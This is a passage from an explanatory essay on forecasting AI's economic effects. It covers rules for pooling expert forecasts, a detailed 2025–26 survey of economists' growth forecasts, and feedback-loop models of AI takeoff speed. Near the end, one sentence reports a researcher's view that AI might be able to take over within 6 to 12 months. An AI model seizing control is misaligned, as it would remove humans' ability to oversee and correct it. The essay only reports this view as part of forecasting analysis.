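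Extremizing helped because the Metaculus community used to be underconfident, by about 22% before 2020 on one measure. From 2020 until the comparison in 2021, it was underconfident by only 4%. When the exponent for each question was estimated from the previous hundred questions, as it would have to be in real use, extremizing did about as well as not extremizing over the last two hundred questions.

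Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice of combination rule. Without that weight, the geometric mean's Brier score worsened from 0.116 to 0.130, a bigger change than switching to the plain average caused. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) also found that most of the methods it compared performed very similarly, though most beat the simple average and the median.

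### Do these results apply to growth in 2050?

We mostly can't learn from these tests how well a rule handles distant or rare events. Most of the questions had answers soon, and few depended on anything as rare as explosive growth. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes". If an event has a true chance of 1%, always saying 5% worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0016, and always saying 0.01% worsens it by 0.0001. Both are smaller than the gaps between most rows of the table, so a rule could be badly wrong about rare events and still score best.

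The case for extremizing is weaker too, because it depends on forecasters having different evidence, as they might about an election or a border dispute. Economists who disagree about growth in 2050 have mostly read the same papers. They differ over which model to believe, for example whether the tasks that AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. When forecasters share the same evidence, their agreement doesn't justify a combined forecast more extreme than their own. An analyst also can't estimate the extremizing exponent, because no comparable questions have resolved.

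Disagreement over models is another reason to use the linear pool. Cooke's results support it too, and they come from the most similar kind of exercise, in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. But his questions hardly test the tails, so the results can't show that a linear pool's 1% chance of growth above 30% is accurate.

The linear pool also has a weakness. For the two economists who expect 2% and 10%, it makes growth of 6% look practically impossible, though the truth often lies between two experts. The pooled curve is so low at 6% because both economists gave narrow ranges. If those ranges are only 40% as wide as they should be, as some of the experiments on overconfidence found, each standard deviation should be 2.5 points instead of 1. The curve's height at 6% then rises from less than a thousandth of the height of the peaks to more than half. No pooling rule can replace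 asking the economists again how sure they are.

### Reporting a pooled forecast

The analyst should choose the rules for combining forecasts before seeing the experts' answers, because afterwards she can get almost any number she likes by her choice of rule. She needs one rule for accuracy and another to show how the experts disagree.

For yes-or-no questions that resolve within a year or two, the geometric mean of odds is a good choice for accuracy, but any answers of 0% or 100% need checking first. Extremizing is justified only if the same forecasters have been underconfident on many earlier questions of the same kind. For growth decades ahead, the median at each quantile is a reasonable central estimate, since it doesn't depend on the unit and one extreme answer can't move it far. The evidence for using it is thin, though, and there is little reason to trust the tails of the resulting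 distribution.

The analyst should take the spread and the tail probabilities from the linear pool, because it keeps every forecaster's tail in proportion to her weight. The analyst should also plot all the individual distributions next to the pooled curve, because the curve alone doesn't always show whether its width comes from each forecaster's uncertainty or from disagreement among them.

For the three people in the first example, a fair report would be: "The forecasts of growth above 10% were 1%, 5% and 40%. Their average is 15%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 7%. The difference comes almost entirely from one forecaster, whose reasons are given below." Readers can then use those reasons to judge whether 15% is too high or too low.

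If the pooled distribution has two peaks, the report should describe both camps before it gives any combined number. For example, it could say that half the panel expects growth of about 2% and half expects about 10%. Giving only the average of 6% would describe a future that nobody on the panel predicted, and a ministry that budgeted for it would be prepared for neither camp's forecast.

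## What a detailed survey of growth forecasts did and found

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran an unusually detailed survey of how people expect AI to affect economic growth. They used many of the techniques described so far, including scenarios, quantiles, consistency checks and two ways of pooling. The typical economist expected impressive AI but ordinary economic growth. The survey is good evidence about the middle of economists' forecasts but poor evidence about the extremes.

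### The respondents and the questions

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Answering the questions took about eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, and people in every group could win prizes for their written reasoning.

Every respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent and does years of research in months or days, and robots can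 wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home in the world. A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios don't assume that anyone uses these systems, so a respondent could assume rapid progress and still expect employers to adopt AI slowly.

Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be a future expert panel's most common choice, which avoids the wording problem in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey. But the question sheet also quoted the results of that survey, in which experts had expected 47.9% of such a panel to choose "moderate" and 22.3% to choose "rapid". The economists' average probability for the moderate scenario was 47.4%, so some of them may have anchored on the quoted figure.

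They then forecast average yearly growth in inflation-adjusted US output over two five-year periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only a median for the slow and moderate scenarios.

### The forecasts

The table gives the median answer in each group. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

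| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

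US growth averaged 2.4% over the five years before the survey. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be about 1.5 times that rate, and the AI experts expect 2.2 times. These are large increases by ordinary standards, though a multiplier of 1.5 is far below ten. Growth averaged about 4.1% in the postwar boom of 1951 to 1973, when the population was also growing faster. Even the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

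Economists expected bigger changes in how many people work and how wealth is distributed. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%.

Some of these medians combine two groups with different forecasts and don't represent either one. The median superforecaster forecast for participation in 2050 was about 55%. Among the ten superforecasters who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario, the median was 30%, and among the 22 who expected slower growth, it was 59%.

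Karger and colleagues combined the economists' growth forecasts in two ways. For their main results, they took the median at each quantile, which gives an 80% range of 1.0% to 4.0% for overall growth in 2025–29. They also fitted a curve to each economist's answers and combined the curves in a linear pool, which gives an 80% range about a quarter wider, from 0.73% to 4.56%. In the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile is 5.5% for 2025–29 and 7.0% for 2045–49 using medians, and 6.42% and 8.43% using the pool. The pooled figures and the 14% chance of rapid progress together imply about a 1.4% chance that progress is rapid and growth in the late 2040s exceeds 8.4%.

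### The growth periods fit the scenarios badly

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth period, 2025–29, ends about a year earlier. Respondents who assumed rapid progress were therefore forecasting growth over five years in which the most capable systems might not yet exist. This makes their forecasts bolder than they look, because any acceleration may have to come late in the period. If growth is 2.2% in each of the first three years, it has to reach 5% in each of the last two to average 3.3% over all five, and almost 11% to average 5.5%, the economists' 90th percentile.

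The later period has a different problem, because the scenarios don't cover anything after 2030. One economist wrote that there was a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050 whichever scenario came true, and gave high growth rates for all three. For someone with that view, the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts is a poor measure of AI's total effect. Another economist pointed out that growth will be fastest while industries are adopting the technology. If that happens from 2040 to 2045, growth over the following five years could be ordinary. The survey would record 3% growth for an economy that grew by 20% a year through the 2030s and then slowed to 3%.

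### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham looked at why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much. He concluded that most forecasters would expect similar economic effects from a given level of AI, but disagree about whether AI will reach that level.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled growth forecasts into four parts. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only in the rapid scenario.

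| Source of variance | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Uncertainty within each forecast accounts for by far the largest part of the variance. Much of this uncertainty is presumably about recessions, immigration and wars, and would exist without AI. Nearly all the variance that comes from disagreement is about what growth would be in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about economics, rather than about how likely each scenario is.

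Other results support the same conclusion. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance didn't expect faster growth under it by 2030 than the others did. Their median forecast for that scenario was 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for the others. Their overall growth forecasts were only slightly higher, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%.

The 0.3% is less damning for Cunningham than it looks, though. In this method, the variance from disagreement about AI progress is

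(mean growth in the rapid scenario − mean growth in the others)² × variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario.

The two means for 2025–29, calculated from the published shares, are only about one percentage point apart, so even extreme disagreement about AI progress can explain little of the variance. If 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain that it wouldn't happen, their disagreement would have explained only about 5% of it.

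Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which the result reverses. One forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect a little over 2% otherwise. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 3%. The method can therefore produce either result. In the survey, disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for more of the variance because the average economist thinks that even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030.

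That belief is about economics, so it is evidence against Cunningham's view as it applies to these economists. He could still be right about the public argument between people who expect 30% growth and people who expect 2%, few of whom were in the sample.

Two economists who both assume rapid progress may also picture different AI systems, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written reasons mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robots. This argument is stronger for 2025–29 than for 2045–49, because economists who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree about the next fifteen years of progress,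 and all of that disagreement is counted in the "economics" row.

### How far to trust the tails

Karger and colleagues did not ask for the chance that growth would exceed 10% or 30%. Estimating those probabilities requires extending a curve beyond the 90th percentile, and they used normal curves. The median economist's percentiles for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, 1%, 3.5% and 7%, are the same as those of the invented economist questioned earlier. For that invented economist, replacing the normal curve with a power law raised the chance of growth above 30% from practically zero to 1.1%.

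Karger and colleagues also capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth, so that a forecast of 30% counts as 10%. They reasonably worried that a few outliers would otherwise dominate the variance. Moving 2% of the probability in a forecast centred on 3% to 30% growth adds about 14 to the variance, three times the economists' entire variance for 2045–49. With the cap, it adds about 1. But the outliers are the people who expect explosive growth, and the pooled curve can't show how far above 10% their forecasts went. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts put their *median* for 2045–49 at 10% or more, and a quarter put their 90th percentile at 15.9% or more.

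The variance calculation left out some respondents because their fitted curves contradicted one another. The share of economists' distributions lost this way was 11% to 21%, depending on the question, according to the paper's text, but 6% to 16% according to a table in its appendix. For growth, the table gives 7% for 2025–29 and 16% for 2045–49. Karger and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the curves rather than the beliefs, as this example shows. Suppose an economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth are 1%, 2.5% and 4% overall, and 1%, 5% and 9% in the rapid scenario, to which she gives a 10% chance. These answers are consistent: of the ten points of probability she puts on growth above 4%, about six come from the rapid scenario and four from the others. But a normal curve gives her overall forecast a variance of 1.4, while the rapid scenario alone contributes 1.7 (1.0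 from its own spread and 0.7 from its distance from the other scenarios). The remaining scenarios would need a negative variance, so the method excludes her. It tends to exclude people who combine a cautious overall forecast with a dramatic one for rapid progress, and they are the people who think the scenario matters most.

The possibility of catastrophe also caused problems. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if they expected human economic activity to stop. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050, so he entered −100% as his 10th percentile and 20% for the best case. A normal curve with those as its 10th and 90th percentiles has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Even if it were centred on 5%, it would give a three-in-ten chance of growth above 30%, which he clearly didn't believe. A separate question about catastrophe would have avoided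 this.

Several features of the survey probably pulled answers towards the historical record. The forecasting screen showed a chart of past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. They also wrote to experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd, such as forecasts of growth above 30% or of an AI effect in the opposite direction from that forecast by more than 85% of the sample, and told them they didn't have to change anything. After respondents made revisions and the researchers removed answers that were still inconsistent, the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

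The essay *Groupthink* praises the survey's transparency but objects that its scenarios are too optimistic about AI. The worry that they are too conservative seems more serious, since Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, described earlier, found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Karger and colleagues concede that their rapid scenario may not represent the beliefs of people in the industry who expect the most progress.

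Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, so that one economist counted almost 13 times as much as another. This lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. But weighting cannot correct for whatever makes some people more willing than others to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

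The samples are also small. The AI experts' median forecast for the same period is 5.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%, so it isn't clearly different from the economists' 3.5%.

### The case for 30% growth, and the economists' doubts

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy considered whether advanced AI could raise growth tenfold, to around 30% a year. No group in the survey came close to this. The main argument for such growth is about what happens when machines can replace workers, and simple arithmetic shows how it goes. If output depends only on capital, then

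growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out.

With round numbers for a modern economy, that is 0.22 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 2.3%. Today, investing more raises growth only for a while, because there are only so many workers to use the new machines and each extra dollar of capital produces less than the last. But if the machines are the workers, investment can expand the workforce too, and returns needn't fall. Suppose a dollar's worth of AI workers and equipment produces 80 cents of output a year, society reinvests half of that output, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. Growth is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 30%.

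AI that does research adds a second loop. More output pays for more of this AI, whose discoveries raise the output of each dollar of capital, so the growth rate rises. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which these loops lead to ever faster growth.

According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 a roughly 50% chance if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They say regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of aligning AI might prevent it. Their estimate covers the whole century and the survey covers two five-year periods, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the survey's median economist gave growth above 7% in the late 2040s only a 10% chance, even assuming that AI had overtaken people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

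The reason economists gave most often was that new technology spreads slowly. One noted that the median manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity, although he expected AI to be faster. Others mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres, an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars. A few thought rapid progress could itself hold back growth by causing unrest or reducing spending by people who lose their jobs. One said GDP would miss many of the benefits, because free use of a chatbot adds nothing to it and a cheaper medical diagnosis can even lower it.

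Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but less so for the late 2040s, when employers would have had fifteen to twenty years to adopt the technology. If delay were the main obstacle, the rapid forecast should rise a good deal between the two periods, but the economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Some of them think the boom will have ended by then, and the others must think something more lasting than delay will limit growth.

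The most likely candidate is a bottleneck. Suppose AI lets nine-tenths of the economy grow by 30% a year, while the remaining tenth, which still needs people, grows by 2%. If customers buy more of what has become cheap, so that each part keeps its share of spending, total growth is about 27%. If they will only buy the two in fixed proportions, total growth falls to 2%. Actual growth depends on how well AI's products can replace what only people can provide, and we can't determine that from past data because no economy has automated nine-tenths of its work.

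Most models that predict small effects assume much weaker AI. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on the adoption he considers realistic in the near term. This doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who assume AI that can do nearly anything a worker can. The survey is more useful than most of the published models for judging the effects of strong AI, because its economists had to assume such AI and still doubted that the effects would be large.

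### A second panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, who give forecasts every month. In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of the growth survey, which reached more people than the original, including 231 experts and 706 members of the public. Karger and colleagues compare the median answers.

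| Group | Chance of rapid scenario: original survey | Panel | Growth 2045–49, rapid: original survey | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The panel's economists gave the rapid scenario twice the probability that the original group did, perhaps because they were reacting to several more months of AI progress, or perhaps just because they were different kinds of economists. Their median forecast for overall growth in 2025–29 was still the same, 2.5%. This is expected, because if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten points adds only 0.1 points to the overall forecast. The same increase in probability would add 2.7 points for people who expect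 rapid progress to add 27.

The panel also contains a larger group with extreme views. A quarter of its AI experts gave a median growth forecast of 11.1% or higher for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. Two separate samples have now included a sizable minority of AI experts who expect growth of 10% or more if progress is rapid, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey.

The panel is ongoing, so researchers can track how its forecasts change. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on human society by 2040, the first time it had collected updates on that question. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers a later wave, reports forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody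 can currently eradicate. Growth figures largely miss such benefits, so someone can expect them and still forecast 3.5% growth.

### What respondents wanted governments to do

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists liked the targeted ones best. About 72% supported retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for each displaced worker, and 62% supported more generous unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs to automation. About 56% backed a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure.

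The public was much keener on broad programmes than economists were. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 14% of economists. For a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, support was 48% among the public and 37% among economists. Different expectations about growth can't explain this, since the two groups' overall forecasts were almost the same.

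The economists' forecasts of each policy's effects don't explain their preferences either. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most, by one percentage point overall by 2030 and two in the rapid scenario, but many opposed it because they thought the government would create unproductive jobs. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but some supported it as a way to keep society stable.

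Respondents said which policies they supported without assuming a particular scenario, so the 14% support for a job guarantee applies to the future that economists thought likely, with 2.5% growth and 61% of adults in the labour force by 2030. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario also expected labour force participation in that scenario to fall to about 47% by 2050. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if progress was rapid, and some economists thought a job guarantee could then help growth by keeping up demand. Nobody asked the economists which policies they would support in the rapid scenario.

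## Forecasting takeoff speed from a model with elicited inputs

The growth survey specified how capable AI would be in 2030, but respondents had to guess how it would develop afterwards. That guess depends largely on takeoff speed, which is hard to judge directly because better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. A small difference in the strength of this feedback loop can make a takeoff ten times longer or shorter.

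The alternative is to build a model of the loop and elicit its inputs. The modeller writes down equations and gets a distribution for each input, from data where there are any and from people's judgment where there aren't. A computer then draws one value from each distribution and runs the equations, which gives one possible takeoff. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year is the model's probability of such a takeoff. This helps because an expert may have no idea how likely a takeoff that fast is but still have a view on how much better the best researchers are than typical ones. The result still depends on judgment, though, both for inputs that lack data and for the choice of equations.

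### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Davidson's takeoff ran from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, whereas AI Futures Project uses milestones that are mostly about AI research:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather do without all its human researchers than without AI |
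| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work |
| Superintelligence | AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all mental work |

A reader of AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that no company ever faces the choice that defines an automated coder, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether AI had met the definition. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. The group agreed that its definition is weak but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. A model can run on such a definition, but the forecast will be hard to score later.

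### The feedback loop

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and let *R* be research effort. A common equation for software progress is

growth rate of *S* = *R* × *S*^(−*β*),

where *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort rises as the software improves. If *R* is proportional to *S*^*α*, then

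growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*α* − *β*).

Progress accelerates if *α* is greater than *β*, which means the returns parameter *r* = *α*/*β* is above 1. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(*β* − *α*) times as long as the one before.

Here are two runs in which research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency (*α* = 1) and the first doubling takes six months. In the low run *β* is 1.25, so *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. In the high run *β* is 0.5, so *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long.

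| Software efficiency (start = 1) | Low run (*r* = 0.8) | High run (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 8 | 22 months | 13 months |
| 32 | 44 months | 17 months |
| 1,024 | 148 months | 20 months |

A takeoff from 2 to 4 lasts seven months in the low run and four in the high run, so the dispute about *r* hardly matters. A takeoff from 2 to 1,024 lasts almost twelve years in the low run and just over one in the high run. Two forecasters can therefore roughly agree about takeoff speed when the milestones are close together and, with the same beliefs, disagree tenfold when they are far apart.

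The high run can't go on as the equation describes, because software efficiency would become infinite before the end of the 21st month. Software must have some limit, and a company has to train new models before it benefits from better training methods. The need for computing power also pushes back. If it matters as much as labour and its supply is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by a factor of only √2, which makes *α* 0.5. In the high run, every doubling now takes six months, and the thousandfold gain takes five years instead of 20 months. (New chips keep arriving in practice, so progress can stay fast for a while even if *r* is below 1.)

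The past rate of algorithmic progress gives some idea of *β*, but it can mislead because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If researchers found such an algorithm years ago and it became valuable only as training runs grew, part of the apparent software progress came from more computing power. A takeoff driven by software alone wouldn't have that growth in computing power, so the estimate of *r* would be too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for the size of training runs to change much. He wants the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

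### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Davidson's 2023 model measured progress toward human-level AI in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. He estimated, based partly on the human brain, that training human-level AI with the methods of the time would take about 10^35 calculations. Training GPT-4 had taken about 10^24, so the requirement for AI able to do 20% of tasks had to lie somewhere in between. His model simulated how investment and automated research would close the remaining gap, and his central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take about three years.

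With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations are the same, but both inputs grew faster than he had expected.

The AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025, uses a trend in what AI can do instead of the comparison with the brain. It has three stages.

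The model starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and the model extrapolates the trend to that point, allowing for AI's help with research and for slower growth in computing power and staff. In the next stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches the best human researcher's, it can do all the research. In the last stage, AI improves itself until there is no room left for improvement or a lack of computing power holds it back.

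Lifland and Kokotajlo each supply their own inputs to the model, and in April 2026 AI Futures Project traced how much each disagreement affected the forecast. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, while Lifland thought it needed 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's delayed the automated coder's forecast arrival by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. A 125-fold increase would take 28 months if the time horizon doubled every four months, but the doublings speed up in the model.

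The most important input to the takeoff forecast, by far, was how quickly AI's research taste improves, and nobody has a long record of measurements from which to estimate it. Kokotajlo set the slope of this improvement at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to Lifland's slope lengthened takeoff, the time from automated coder to superintelligence, from 1 year to 1.75 years.

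In December, 26% of the runs with Lifland's inputs went from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. His own probabilities were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips, which could keep a takeoff going even if software progress slowed. Kokotajlo also shifted probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, though he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

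### What changed after *AI 2027*

The group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, produced much faster takeoffs. With its median inputs, each doubling of AI's speedup of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, almost the same as in the high run above. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if research taste is the only thing that improves, as in the low run. But the uncertainty is wide. Doublings got shorter in 38% of runs, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the old model.

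The median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder, moved about five years later. The group attributes roughly one year of that to revised inputs, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to counting the computing power that experiments need, and two to a smaller contribution from AI before it can do all the coding. The old timelines model had assumed, without anyone noticing, that software progress never gets harder, which means setting *β* to zero in the equation above. The model also had a bug that made partly automated research too fast.

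New evidence changed the forecast less than these corrections did. The original forecast's distribution covered uncertainty about the inputs, but it couldn't account for a mistake in the equations.

### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project reports that in January the group switched the model's website from Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion over whose forecast it showed. The following month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A critic pointed out that, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, AI's speedup of research, the quantity closest to the feedback loop, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's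 authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

In April, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, both at least a year earlier than before.

The August update added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, so AI added 1 to a programmer's normal speed of 1. He expected this addition to double every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, or an addition of 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival at about May 2028. Employee surveys at Anthropic, after a correction for an unusually capable model, implied a doubling time of about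 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months.

AI Futures Project also began simulating the training runs that AI needs before it can use better software, which made the modeled takeoffs somewhat slower. It made clear that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which some authors had been assuming all along without saying so. A reader who expects governments to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than the forecasts give.

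METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was a much bigger shock. The speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred from it had looked very unlikely in their own model. They responded by estimating the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
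| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speedup per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All the authors now expected the milestone in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

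The early date in the last row comes from keeping only the runs that matched the November speedup, which were few and had extreme inputs. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because progress between the two dates was slower than in a typical run that matched November alone.

The measurement behind the shock is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment, reports METR's statistical estimate as 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its speedup is about 1.3 under the all-developer estimate, compared with 1.7 under the 1.9 estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company and saw evidence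 that outsiders can't, but METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other forecasters also changed their forecasts. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Nearly all of them were reacting to one assessment of one company, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment itself.

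### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with 8, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected that the larger model was too sensitive to the time horizon. By his account, changing the input that controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

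His model uses the equation for software progress given earlier, with

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *α* and *ζ* measure how much labour and computing power contribute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of them doubles the labour available for each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. If *α* is 0.2, around the middle of Kwa's range, the hundredfold increase raises research output only 2.5 times. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%.

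Kwa draws the inputs from triangular distributions, each defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For example, *β* lies between 0.3 and 1, and AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Most runs end with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though the model leaves out research taste and complete automation, which drive the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Kwa doesn't offer his model as a forecast of takeoff after that point. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

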